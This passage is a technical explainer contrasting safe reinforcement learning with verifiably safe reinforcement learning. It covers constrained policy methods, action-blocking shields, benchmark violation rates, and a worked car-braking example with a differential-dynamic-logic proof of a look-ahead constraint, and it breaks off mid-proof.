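# Verifiably safe and safe reinforcement learning: why it matters to prove that a safety constraint is sufficient

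## Obeying a safety constraint and proving that it is enough

Safe reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns by trial and error while obeying a safety constraint, a rule about which actions it may take. Verifiably safe reinforcement learning adds a machine-checked proof that obeying the rule keeps the system safe, under a stated model of how the world behaves. The two are easy to confuse because both use a rule that somebody believes is good, but without the proof nobody has shown that the rule is sufficient. Much of the work concerns machines that move, such as cars, trains, drones and robots, where a single bad action can injure somebody.

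### A car that learns to follow another

Suppose one car is following another on a straight road and should stay close to it but never hit it. Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* lays out the standard vocabulary for this kind of problem. The program that controls the follower is the agent, and everything outside the program is the environment, including the follower's own engine and brakes. At each time step the agent receives the state, here the gap between the cars and how fast it is changing. It picks an action: brake, accelerate or hold. One step later it receives a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A designer might choose +1 for every second spent at a good following distance and −100 for a collision.

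A policy is the agent's rule for turning states into actions. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward over time, usually with a discount so that later rewards count for less. At the start the agent has no information about which actions earn reward, so it has to explore. For example, it must sometimes accelerate at a gap of twenty metres to find out what happens when it does.

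The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) is the reward, and γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the designer has to choose a description of the state that makes this true. The gap between the cars is not enough, because what happens next also depends on whether they are closing on each other. Once the state includes their relative speed, the earlier history of the drive does not help predict the next state.

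The safety problem starts with exploration. An agent that learns about collisions from a penalty has to collide first, probably often. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, write that learning a policy can require millions of unsafe actions. Such actions do no harm in a simulator but are unacceptable on a road. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) identifies unsafe actions during exploration as an obstacle to using reinforcement learning in safety-critical systems.

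Even after training, an agent can still act unsafely despite a penalty. Suppose that following a little closer earns an extra 0.2 in reward on average and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision. With a collision penalty of 100, the added risk lowers the expected reward by only 0.1, so the reward-maximising policy follows closer. A designer can raise the penalty, but has to guess how high it should be, and the agent still has to learn the right behaviour from it. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a penalised agent is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions, even when it acts on the best of its knowledge.

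Safety during training and safety of the finished policy are therefore separate requirements, and neither guarantees the other. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, consider it appropriate to let an agent train freely and then analyse the resulting policy only when the learning phase is not safety-critical. Conversely, an agent restricted to safe actions during training may learn a policy that is unsafe once the restriction is removed. Fulton and Platzer extend their guarantee to the finished policy only if someone supplies a fallback policy already known to be safe.

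### Two promises

Safe reinforcement learning, in the sense that matters here, takes the rule out of the reward and enforces it directly. Write c(s, a) for the safety constraint, a test that comes out true or false for each action in each state. For the car it might be "accelerate only if enough braking distance remains". The first promise is that the agent obeys the constraint throughout, training included:

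> For every step t, c(sₜ, aₜ) is true.

Nobody wants the constraint for its own sake, though. What people care about is the safety property, "the follower has not hit the leader". The second promise connects the two, within an environment model M, which consists of the equations that say how the cars move:

> For every run of M that starts in a permitted initial state, if c(sₜ, aₜ) is true at every step t, then the safety property is true in every state of the run.

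A safety constraint is sufficient if obeying it keeps the system safe. Safe reinforcement learning ensures that the agent obeys the constraint but assumes that the constraint is sufficient, which verifiably safe reinforcement learning proves.

The second promise is a claim about a rule and some physics, not about a reward, policy or learning algorithm. Engineers can therefore prove it before training begins, and the same proof applies to any learner for which the first promise holds. A sufficient constraint typically permits several actions in the same state, and the proof establishes that each of them is safe without showing which is the most useful. For example, a follower that keeps dropping further behind is safe from collisions but isn't doing its job. Fulton and Platzer give this as the reason reinforcement learning is worth having even when the model is accurate.

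They write the second promise as a single formula in differential dynamic logic, a logic for stating what holds in every state that a program can reach when it interacts with physical motion:

`init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe`

In this formula, `ctrl` stands for picking any action that the constraint permits, and `plant` for letting the cars move according to their differential equations until the next decision. The star repeats the pair any number of times. The square brackets mean "in every state that such a run can reach", and the arrow restricts the claim to runs that begin in a state satisfying `init`. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for a train that must stop before a given point on the track.

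The star allows any number of repetitions, so the guarantee covers a drive of any length. It also covers the moments between decisions, because the motion in `plant` may stop at any instant and `safe` must hold there too. If the controller allowed a collision between two checks that both found a gap, the formula would be false. These guarantees don't depend on the particular logic. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a workshop paper by Fulton and others, names temporal logic and hybrid automata as alternatives.

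A constraint that forbids every action trivially satisfies the second promise as stated, because only runs of zero steps obey it. A less extreme constraint might permit actions for a while and then leave the agent in a state where it permits none. A useful constraint must therefore also leave at least one permitted action in every state that an obedient agent can reach. Hunt and colleagues list this among their assumptions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) builds it into the definition of a verified action, which requires every state the action may lead to to be safe and to offer another verified action. Fulton and Platzer's formal treatment allows dead ends, and the learning process terminates there. This works mathematically, but a car at speed has no such option, and Fulton and Platzer note that models of this kind are often broken.

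From these two promises, Fulton and Platzer prove that if the formula is valid and the environment moves as `plant` describes, then every state the agent visits while learning is safe.

A proof that a safety constraint is sufficient still relies on an accurate model. Fulton and Platzer open their paper by conceding that verification gives confidence "only if reality matches the verified model". The proof is still valuable because the belief that a constraint is sufficient combines a claim about physics with reasoning, and people get the reasoning wrong. For instance, a rule that only forbids a car to occupy an obstacle's position ignores the distance the car needs to stop. A proof establishes that the reasoning is correct and leaves the claim about physics, which engineers can compare with measurements. Checking only for compliance would not reveal a bad rule, since a log can show perfect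 compliance right up to the crash.

### Where the distinction comes from

Restricting an agent to actions known in advance to be safe was an old idea by 2018. Fulton and Platzer, then both at Carnegie Mellon University, focused on how those actions were known to be safe. They described their main novelty as replacing "ad-hoc sources of knowledge about how to act safely" with results from formal verification, and they called the outcome provably safe learning. They used the word "verifiably" in the title of a later paper, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which deals with cases where no single accurate model is available at design time.

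Fulton then worked on the idea at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, where he, Hunt and others built Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), which applies a proved constraint to an agent that takes images as input. In the README for the project's code, IBM describes safe reinforcement learning as learning while continuously maintaining a safety specification, and calls it verifiably safe when "formal, computer-checked proofs" support the constraints. IBM's stated reason for wanting these proofs is that safety constraints are hard to get right.

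### What the proof consists of

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a precisely stated specification. Verifying a car-following program means describing the program and the cars' motion mathematically, then proving that the specification holds in every situation the description allows, including the infinitely many that no test will reach. Sometimes software can do this by exploring every possible state. In other cases people construct a deductive proof with the help of a program. The car-following formula is proved this way, and others have used the same approach to verify a compiler and the core of an operating system. Either way, the result applies to the mathematical description, not directly to the real system. Checking that the specification captures what people actually want is a separate task, which engineers call validation.

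In a machine-checked proof, a program has confirmed every step. Mathematicians normally leave out routine steps and trust the reader to fill them in, but *Formal Proof* (Hales, 2008) defines a formal proof as one that leaves nothing out and is checked "all the way back to the fundamental axioms". The checker can have bugs too, so the standard safeguard is to keep the part that every proof relies on very small. In HOL Light, Hales's example, the kernel that implements the axioms and rules of inference takes fewer than 500 lines of code, and every theorem must go through it. Hales reports that users of the leading systems had found about three to five bugs in each over 15 to 20 years. He knew of only one proof ever retracted because of a fault in the prover, and that prover was not one he counted among the best.

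Fulton and Platzer's checker, KeYmaera X, has the same design. It is a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, with a core of about 2,000 lines that contains the logic's axioms, including those about motion. The procedures that search for a proof are outside this core. A bug in one of them may cause it to fail to find a proof, but cannot make the core accept a false one. The core does not check whether the equations fit the actual brakes, so the equations belong to the trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not examine but that must be right for the guarantee to hold.

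### "Provably", "verified" and "verifiably" safe

Researchers use these three words for guarantees of quite different strength, and readers can seldom tell from a paper's title which guarantee it provides.

Some safety guarantees cover only a limited number of steps. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train controllers that a neural-network verifier certifies as safe for the first K steps. They give the example of a drone that needs 50 steps to get past a set of obstacles. In their test runs, the controllers stayed safe far beyond K, but the method does not rule out a collision at a later step.

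Safety guarantees also differ in their degree of certainty. Krasowski and colleagues sort safe reinforcement learning into soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees, and reserve "provably safe" for hard guarantees that hold in both training and operation. Their definition still allows a guarantee to end with the episode and does not require a machine to check the proof. Other researchers accept a small chance of failure from the outset. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that standard probabilistic shields, which block actions that look too risky, do not keep the overall probability of disaster below the stated limit. These shields judge each action locally, and two actions that both pass can together exceed the limit. Feng and colleagues prove the constraint in differential dynamic logic but estimate unknown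 quantities, such as the slope of the track, from noisy measurements, so the overall guarantee is probabilistic.

Safety proofs also differ in whether people or software checked them. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) claims safety at all time steps for systems whose dynamics are known and deterministic. Its theorems have written proofs in an appendix, so a reader has to trust human checking of the argument. Fulton and Platzer's work uses both kinds of checking. KeYmaera X checks the formula about the cars, while the theorem that extends the result to a learning agent has a written proof in a technical report.

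A guarantee may also hold only for familiar situations. *SafeAdapt* (2026) offers "provably safe" policy updates, certified within the distribution of the demonstration data. This is useful for an agent that must learn a second task without forgetting how to be safe at the first, but the guarantee does not cover every state the agent could reach.

From here on, "safe reinforcement learning" means learning under a constraint that the designers assume is correct. "Verifiably safe reinforcement learning" means learning under a constraint that a machine-checked proof shows to be sufficient, for unlimited time and in every state the environment model allows. Where a method offers a different guarantee, such as one that covers a bounded horizon, holds with some probability or rests on a paper proof, this report specifies it.

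## How safe reinforcement learning enforces a constraint it has been given

Könighofer and colleagues sort safe reinforcement learning methods by where the designer puts the safety rule: in the reward, in a separate cost function, or in a component that blocks actions at runtime. Only blocking fully guarantees that the agent obeys the constraint at every step. Most research nevertheless uses rewards and costs. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the main advantage of these methods is that they don't require a model of the system.

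### Penalties in the reward

A designer can add a penalty by choosing a cost k(s, a) and a weight w, and training the agent on R(s, a) − w·k(s, a) with any ordinary learning algorithm. For example, the cost could be 1 for every step on which the follower is within five metres of the leader and 0 otherwise. As with the collision penalty earlier, the penalty gives no guarantee about the cost, and the result depends on how well the designer chose w.

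Choosing w well is hard because the designer cares about the levels of performance and constraint satisfaction, which w doesn't set directly. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a weight sets only a trade-off between the two. Designers therefore search for a usable value by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. In one of the paper's examples, where at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, the search took seven runs.

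A penalty weight that suits one task can be too strict or too lenient for another. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared safe learning methods on simulated robots, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. One method subtracted the cost from the reward with a weight of 1 on every task. On the easiest level of Point Goal, where a small robot moves between targets and avoids hazards, this agent ended with an average cost of 10.2 and a reward of 27.1. A weight of 1 was too strict here, since a method that adjusts the weight as it learns stayed just under the cost limit and earned a reward of 34.3. On Point Push, where the same robot pushes a block to a target, a weight of 1 was far too lenient, and the average cost was 150.8. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that the largest weight that left agents with at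 least 75% of their unpenalised return was 1 in one environment and 30 in two others.

Sometimes no penalty weight works. Ramirez and colleagues consider minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε < 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, where sin x is exactly at the limit. Replacing the limit with a penalty of weight w means minimising cos x + w sin x, and the minimum is always at an end of the interval. If w is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 exceeds the limit. If w is above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is further below the limit than it needs to be. This happens because the problem is non-convex. Training a neural network is also non-convex, so raising the weight may switch an agent from violating the constraint to being overly cautious, with no acceptable behaviour in between.

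They also worry about accountability. Lowering a penalty's weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible change that others can contest. They do not object to penalties for soft preferences, such as a smooth ride.

### A limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process states the limit directly. The designer supplies the cost function k and a limit d, and the agent has to solve:

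> maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to K(π) = E[Σ γᵗ k(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here π is the policy and E is the average over the runs that π can produce. The agent estimates both sums from experience, so the designer doesn't need to write equations of motion.

Lagrangian methods keep the penalty but let the algorithm set its weight, now written λ. The algorithm trains the policy to maximise J(π) − λ(K(π) − d), and as training proceeds it updates the weight with a step size η:

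> λ ← max(0, λ + η(K(π) − d))

With d = 25 and η = 0.01, a measured cost of 40 raises λ by 0.15, and a measured cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation". Learning the weight removes most of the guesswork in choosing it, but λ rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) therefore describes these methods as safe once learning has converged, but without a safety guarantee for the policies during training. The cost can also swing above and below d as the policy and λ adjust to each other. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most algorithms fail to settle on a consistently safe policy because of oscillation near the limit.

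Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep the policy within the limit throughout training. Their method, CPO, picks each new policy from those close to the current one:

> maximise J(π) subject to K(π) ≤ d and D(π_old, π) ≤ δ

D measures how differently two policies choose their actions, averaged over the states the old policy visits. The steps must be small because the algorithm predicts the new policy's reward and cost from data the old policy gathered, and those predictions get worse as the policies diverge. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that lowers the cost most. Achiam and colleagues prove "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" for the idealised update. In practice the algorithm uses estimates, and *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning*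 (2021) attributes CPO's remaining violations in complicated environments to approximation errors.

### What an average limit permits

Even a policy that satisfies K(π) ≤ d exactly may crash. Suppose a crash costs 100 and ends the drive, nothing else costs anything, and d is 25. Leaving out the discount for the moment, a policy that crashes on one drive in four has an expected cost of

> 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25

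and so meets the limit. In general, if every crash costs M, the limit allows a crash probability of up to d/M. To hold crashes to one drive in a million, the designer would have to set d to 0.0001, and checking that a policy meets such a limit would take millions of drives.

Discounting makes this worse. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 adds only 100 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.66 to the discounted cost, so a policy that crashes at step 500 of every drive would still satisfy a limit of 25. Researchers, including Tomilin and colleagues, usually evaluate policies by their undiscounted costs, which at least exposes late crashes.

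Setting d to 0 closes the gap in theory. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if violations have probability zero. This turns the average limit into a hard constraint, which Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue is the right formulation wherever a violation would be catastrophic. But it causes a problem for Lagrangian methods. The measured cost can't fall below a limit of zero, so λ can never decrease, even after it has grown too large.

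### How often current algorithms violate their limits

Wagner and colleagues trained ten standard algorithms with a limit of 0 on tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used benchmark of simulated robots. Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps, with five runs from different random starting points. After training, they counted the episodes without a violation.

On the hardest level of Point Goal, the algorithms violated the constraint in 12% to 85% of episodes. The two safest, CPO and its variant C-TRPO, violated it in 14% and 12%, but their average rewards were negative, which can happen on this task when a robot moves away from its goal. Wagner and colleagues' own algorithm earned a positive reward but violated the constraint in 32% of episodes. Results were better on easier tasks. A one-legged hopping robot trained with CPO stayed under a speed limit in every episode counted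 and earned about the same reward as one trained with Wagner and colleagues' algorithm.

They then raised the limit to 15 for four of the algorithms. The table shows the share of episodes in each of two tasks that had at least one violation. In Car Circle, a wheeled robot must circle without crossing a boundary, and in Swimmer Velocity, a swimming robot must stay under a speed limit.

| Algorithm | Car Circle, limit 0 | Car Circle, limit 15 | Swimmer Velocity, limit 0 | Swimmer Velocity, limit 15 |
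|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19% | 56% | 67% | 100% |
| CPO | 1% | 46% | 1% | 99.9% |
| RCPO (Lagrangian) | 10% | 39% | 33% | 100% |
| C-TRPO | 3% | 31% | 3% | 99% |

The swimmer shows the effect of an average limit most clearly. All four algorithms learned to use their allowance of 15, and nearly every episode then included some speeding.

Tomilin and colleagues ran a larger comparison under the more usual limit of 25. They trained seven safe learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs of 500 million steps each, and averaged the cost of each final policy over 128 episodes. A Lagrangian method, PPO-Lagrangian, was the safest, keeping its average cost within the limit in 96% of the combinations of task and level. The fixed penalty did so in 50%, and an algorithm that ignored costs did so in 12%. PPO-Lagrangian's safety reduced its performance.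 On the hardest level of Point Goal it earned a reward of 7.0, while P3O, a method that raises its penalty when the agent exceeds the limit, earned 56.0 and also stayed within the limit.

Final averages don't show whether a method exceeded its cost limit during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods as they trained on the easiest level of each task. In the task that gives a simulated humanoid a speed limit, all four methods ended within the cost limit, but three exceeded it while learning. P3O's overshoot, averaged over all of training, was larger than the cost limit itself.

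Some of the poor rewards in these comparisons may come from tuning. Changing one general setting of the learning algorithm raised three methods' rewards on Point Push from between 25 and 34 to about 81 and barely changed their costs. Wagner and colleagues also ran the ten algorithms with default settings at a limit of 0, which most of them were not designed for. Still, the 2019 benchmark Safety Gym had already shown that constrained algorithms sometimes exceed their limits, especially early in training.

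### Blocking unsafe actions one at a time

The remaining approach checks each action against the safety constraint c(s, a). Krasowski and colleagues divide these methods into masking, replacement and projection, according to how they handle an action that violates the constraint.

Take a gap at which c permits the follower to hold its speed or brake but not to accelerate. Suppose the policy would accelerate with probability 0.5, hold with probability 0.3 and brake with probability 0.2. Masking removes acceleration before the agent chooses and rescales the rest:

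> π_masked(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(a′ | s) for each permitted a, with the sum running over the permitted actions a′

The agent now holds with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4. Replacement lets the agent choose first and substitutes a permitted action if the choice fails the test. The car then brakes with probability 0.7 if the substitute is always braking, or 0.45 if it is a random permitted action.

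Projection suits actions that are numbers, such as an acceleration, and executes the permitted action closest to the one the agent chose:

> ã = the permitted â that minimises dist(a, â)

If the agent asks for 2 m/s² and c allows at most 0.5, the car accelerates at 0.5.

All three methods keep c true at every step, during and after training, however badly the agent has learned. This works only if c always leaves a permitted action and a computer can find one in time. Masking has the strictest requirements because it needs a reasonably complete set of permitted actions in each state, while replacement needs only a test of whether an action is permitted and one fallback action. During training, projection makes the agent try actions on the edge of the permitted set disproportionately often. When a filter overrides the agent, someone has to decide which action to credit with the reward. Könighofer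 and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the car actually took.

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor and found no safety violations with any of them. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Performance improved further when they added a penalty each time the filter intervened. A badly chosen penalty weight does much less damage in this role, because it can slow learning but can't let an unsafe action through. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives conditions under which an agent behind a filter eventually does as well as one trained directly under hard constraints.

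### What the methods take as given

These methods all assume, without checking, that the rule they enforce is correct. For penalties and constrained Markov decision processes, that rule is the cost function k, and for filters it is c.

In Tomilin and colleagues' version of Point Push, only contact between the robot and a hazard counts as a cost, and the block passes through hazards freely. An agent could therefore keep its cost at zero while pushing the block through every hazard in the arena. This simplification is harmless in a simulator, but in a warehouse the same cost function would record zero cost even if the robot pushed a crate into people.

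A designer can avoid the problem by letting the cost k count the harm itself, such as collisions. A cost of zero then means that the safety property held. But the agent now has to learn from collisions, and the evidence that it has learned to avoid them is statistical. If 128 test episodes all passed without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 2.3% of episodes at the 95% confidence level.

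Alternatively, k or c can describe something that comes before the harm, such as following too closely. The agent can then learn the rule, or have a filter impose it, without hitting anything. Whether the rule prevents collisions depends on speeds, brakes and reaction times, and a filter enforces an inadequate rule just as reliably as an adequate one. Krasowski and colleagues can guarantee that there are no collisions only because they verify actions using a model that covers everything the real system may do.

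### The case for doing without a proof

These methods are still worth using because in many tasks people can measure harm but can't model it. A touch sensor can detect that a robot arm has bumped into something, but people can't write equations for every way the arm might hit a cluttered table. The simulated humanoid in Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark has 17 control inputs and 376 observed quantities, and agents learned to keep it within its cost limit from the cost signal alone. Krasowski and colleagues accept that provably safe methods can't be used without an adequate model.

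Often a limit on average cost is also what the operator wants. Wagner and colleagues, who argue for hard constraints elsewhere, agree that limits on expected cost suit things like battery use and wear. A delivery company, for example, budgets for tyre wear because it can't run its vans without any. Such limits are also easy to adjust. When Tomilin and colleagues set the limit to 15, 25 and 35, PPO-Lagrangian adapted its cost to each. A defender could add that costs measured on the real machine reflect how it actually behaves, whereas a proof gives little assurance if its equations describe the machine wrongly.

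This defence seems right for costs that an operator would budget for, but it is much weaker for a crash that kills someone. No operator gets the risk of a fatal crash down to zero, and Könighofer and colleagues concede that absolute guarantees may be unrealistic for a drone flying among erratic aircraft. But on the harder benchmark tasks, current algorithms still violate their constraints in more than a tenth of episodes even with the limit set to zero, far above any risk that people would accept on a road. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when their algorithm goes into use. A safeguard that blocks individual actions needs a rule for telling safe actions from unsafe ones, and somebody has to establish that the rule is sufficient.

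## Why a plausible constraint fails, and how a proof finds one that suffices

The README for VSRL contains a safety constraint that looks right but isn't. A car at position (car.x, car.y) has to avoid an obstacle at (obs.x, obs.y), and the constraint is:

`car.x != obs.x AND car.y != obs.y`

The symbol `!=` means "is not equal to". IBM points out that this constraint is not sufficient, because a moving car has to start braking well before it reaches the obstacle. The constraint involves only positions, so it can still be true when the car is too close to stop.

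The constraint is also too strict in some situations. Let x be the distance along the road and y the distance across it. A car in the obstacle's lane has the same y-coordinate as the obstacle, so the constraint is false even when the car is a kilometre away. It also becomes false when a car in the next lane draws level with the obstacle, which is harmless. To express "the car is not at the same point as the obstacle", a designer has to join the conditions on x and y with OR.

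With OR, the condition is a reasonable safety property. Fulton, Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *KeYmaera X Tutorial*, use its one-dimensional form, x ≠ m, for a car approaching an obstacle at m. If x ≠ m holds at every instant, the car can't have passed the obstacle, because a car that moves continuously has to be at m before it can be beyond it. But the condition is useless for picking actions, because it gives no warning of a collision. A controller that tests it only at intervals may miss the collision altogether, since a car travelling at 20 m/s moves 10 metres between tests half a second apart.

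### A car 45 metres from an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 45 metres ahead. It can accelerate at A = 2 m/s² or brake at B = 5 m/s². The controller picks one every T = 0.5 seconds and cannot change its choice in between.

Under the position constraint, the car may accelerate whenever it is not at the obstacle, so it may accelerate now and at each of the next four decisions. At the last of these, two seconds in, the car is 1 metre from the obstacle and moving at 24 m/s, and the constraint still holds.

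A designer who remembers the brakes might propose a better rule. A car braking at B takes v/B seconds to stop and covers v²/2B metres, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. The braking-distance constraint lets the car accelerate only if the gap is at least v²/2B. Since 45 is more than 40, the car may accelerate. Half a second later it has covered

> vT + AT²/2 = 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres

so the gap is 34.75 metres. Its speed is now 21 m/s, and its braking distance is 21²/10 = 44.1 metres. Even if it brakes as hard as it can from then on, it hits the obstacle at √(21² − 2 × 5 × 34.75) ≈ 9.7 m/s, or about 35 km/h.

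The mistake is that the constraint tests whether the car could stop if it braked now, when the car is about to accelerate for half a second. A look-ahead constraint tests whether it could still stop afterwards:

> gap ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B

The first two terms are the distance covered while accelerating, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed. At 20 m/s they add up to 54.35 metres. With a gap of 45 metres the car therefore has to brake, and it stops with 5 metres to spare.

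| Constraint | Smallest gap for accelerating at 20 m/s | What can happen from a gap of 45 m |
|---|---|---|
| Position | anything above 0 m | accelerates all the way and hits at 24.1 m/s |
| Braking-distance | 40 m | accelerates once, then brakes and hits at 9.7 m/s |
| Look-ahead | 54.35 m | brakes and stops 5 m short |

The English rule "accelerate only if enough braking distance remains" fits both the braking-distance constraint and the look-ahead constraint, and only the formulas show the difference. Holding speed can also cause a crash. If the braking-distance constraint allowed the car to do so, the gap after half a second would be 35 metres while the braking distance would still be 40 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

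### Why a safety margin doesn't repair it

An obvious repair is to keep the braking-distance constraint and add a few metres. The look-ahead constraint requires more distance than the braking-distance constraint by

> (1 + A/B)(vT + AT²/2)

which is 0.7v + 0.35 metres for this car. That comes to 14.35 metres at 20 m/s and 28.35 metres at 40 m/s. A margin of 15 metres would be enough in town and too small on a motorway. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, warn against this repair, because no fixed margin is large enough for every speed. If the car has a known top speed, a margin chosen for that speed would be safe, but the car would have to keep the same margin when crawling in a queue.

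Whether a car crashes under the braking-distance constraint depends on how its agent drives. The spare distance is the gap minus the braking distance. Braking at full strength leaves it unchanged, because the gap and the braking distance shrink by the same amount. Half a second of acceleration reduces it by 0.7v + 0.35 metres. Once it is negative, the car can't avoid a collision. An agent that accelerates whenever the constraint permits will do so until the spare distance is negative, so it crashes on every approach. An agent that tends to brake early may never crash under the same constraint.

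A constraint's good record with a cautious controller is therefore weak evidence that it is sufficient for a learning agent. If the agent is rewarded for arriving early, training moves it towards accelerating for as long as the constraint allows, which is the behaviour that leads to the crash.

Quesel and colleagues prove that a version of the braking-distance constraint is sufficient for a car that starts braking at the exact instant when the gap shrinks to the braking distance. Such a car would need to sense its position and speed continuously, and they consider this difficult, if not impossible, to build. The look-ahead constraint turns into the braking-distance constraint as T approaches zero. Whether a constraint is sufficient depends on the model, and these models differ in whether they include the half-second between decisions.

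### Describing the system as a hybrid program

The arithmetic so far covers one car at one speed. To prove that the look-ahead constraint is sufficient in general, engineers first need an exact description of everything the car may do. Differential dynamic logic uses hybrid programs for this. They are "hybrid" because they combine decisions, which change a value instantly, with motion, which changes values continuously. They consist of a few kinds of statement:

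| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | gives x the value of e |
| x := * | gives x any real number |
| ?Q | continues if Q is true, otherwise discards the run |
| {x′ = f(x) & Q} | lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time during which Q stays true |
| α ; β | runs α and then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α* | runs α any number of times, including zero |

Here x′ is the rate of change of x. Formally, the meaning of a hybrid program is the set of pairs of states in which the program can reach the second state from the first. As before, [α]P means that P holds in every state that α can reach, while ⟨α⟩P means that P holds in at least one.

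Feng and colleagues write down the train from the first section as follows:

```
Init  ≡  A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ x + v²/2B ≤ e
Ctrl  ≡  (a := −B) ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e) ; a := A)
Plant ≡  t := 0 ; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
Safe  ≡  x ≤ e
```

The formula to prove is Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe. Here x is the train's position, v its speed, a its current acceleration and e the point it must not pass. The gap is e − x, so the test in `Ctrl` is the look-ahead constraint. The test guards only the choice to accelerate. The train may brake in any state, so the controller always has a permitted action.

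`Plant` resets a clock t and lets the train move. The condition t ≤ T means the controller must decide again within T seconds. The condition v ≥ 0 is there because brakes can stop a train but can't make it reverse. The symbol ∪ means the controller can pick either action when both are available, so a proof of the formula covers every choice, including any a learning agent might make.

Conditions like t ≤ T are easy to misuse because they exclude runs from the safety claim. Quesel and colleagues give the example of a cruise control that must never exceed a target speed. If the designer writes "speed at most the target" into `Plant`, the formula is provable even for a controller that always accelerates, because the model itself rules out speeding. The remedy is to let the equations continue on both sides of the target and leave it to the controller to stay below it. They also warn that if a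 designer mistakenly uses a test that can never succeed, such as ?(a² < 0), it discards every run that reaches it, making the safety claim vacuously true for those runs.

The formula ⟨α⟩P is a partial check against controllers that are safe because they never move. For a car that must stop at a traffic light, Fulton and colleagues' tutorial also states that for every position p, the light can be placed so that the car can reach p.

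### The loop invariant

The star in the formula stands for any number of control cycles, so nobody can prove the formula by going through the cycles one at a time. The standard solution is induction with a loop invariant, a condition Inv that satisfies three requirements:

> Init → Inv
>
> Inv → [Ctrl; Plant] Inv
>
> Inv → Safe

If Inv is true at the start, and every cycle that begins with Inv true also ends with Inv true, then Inv is true after any number of cycles. By the last requirement, Inv implies safety, so the system is safe.

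The safety property x ≤ e can't serve as its own invariant. A train one metre short of e and moving at 24 m/s satisfies it, but will soon violate it whatever the controller does. The invariant has to be stronger. Feng and colleagues use the condition from `Init`:

> x + v²/2B ≤ e

In words, the train can still stop in time if it brakes now. This is the same braking-distance formula that fails as a rule for when to accelerate, but it correctly describes the states from which the train can still stop in time. The proof shows that the look-ahead constraint keeps the train within those states.

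Two of the requirements follow immediately. The invariant is true at the start because `Init` contains it. And since v²/2B is never negative, x + v²/2B ≤ e implies x ≤ e, which is `Safe`.

That leaves the cycle itself, and because the controller can do two things, there are two cases. When the train brakes, v′ = −B, and the rate of change of the left side is

> x′ + v·v′/B = v − v = 0

The left side stays constant while the train brakes, so if it was at most e before, it still is.

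When the train accelerates, its position after t seconds is x + vt + At²/2 and its speed is v + At. The left side of the invariant has become

> x + vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/2B

At t = T, this expression is the quantity that the look-ahead constraint requires to be at most e. The invariant must also hold at every earlier moment, since the next decision may come before t = T. The expression's rate of change is (v + At)(1 + A/B). Neither factor is negative, so the expression never decreases. Therefore, if it is at most e at t = T, it is also at most e at every earlier moment.

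This completes the proof. It uses no particular numbers, so it applies to any positive A, B and T and to any starting state in which the train can still stop.

### Where the attempt with the braking-distance constraint breaks

Now suppose the designer had guarded acceleration with x + v²/2B ≤ e instead. The invariant still holds at the start, still implies safety, and still survives braking, because none of those steps involves the guard. Only acceleration changes. The designer now has to show that

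> if x + v²/2B ≤ e, then x + vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/2B ≤ e for every t from 0 to T

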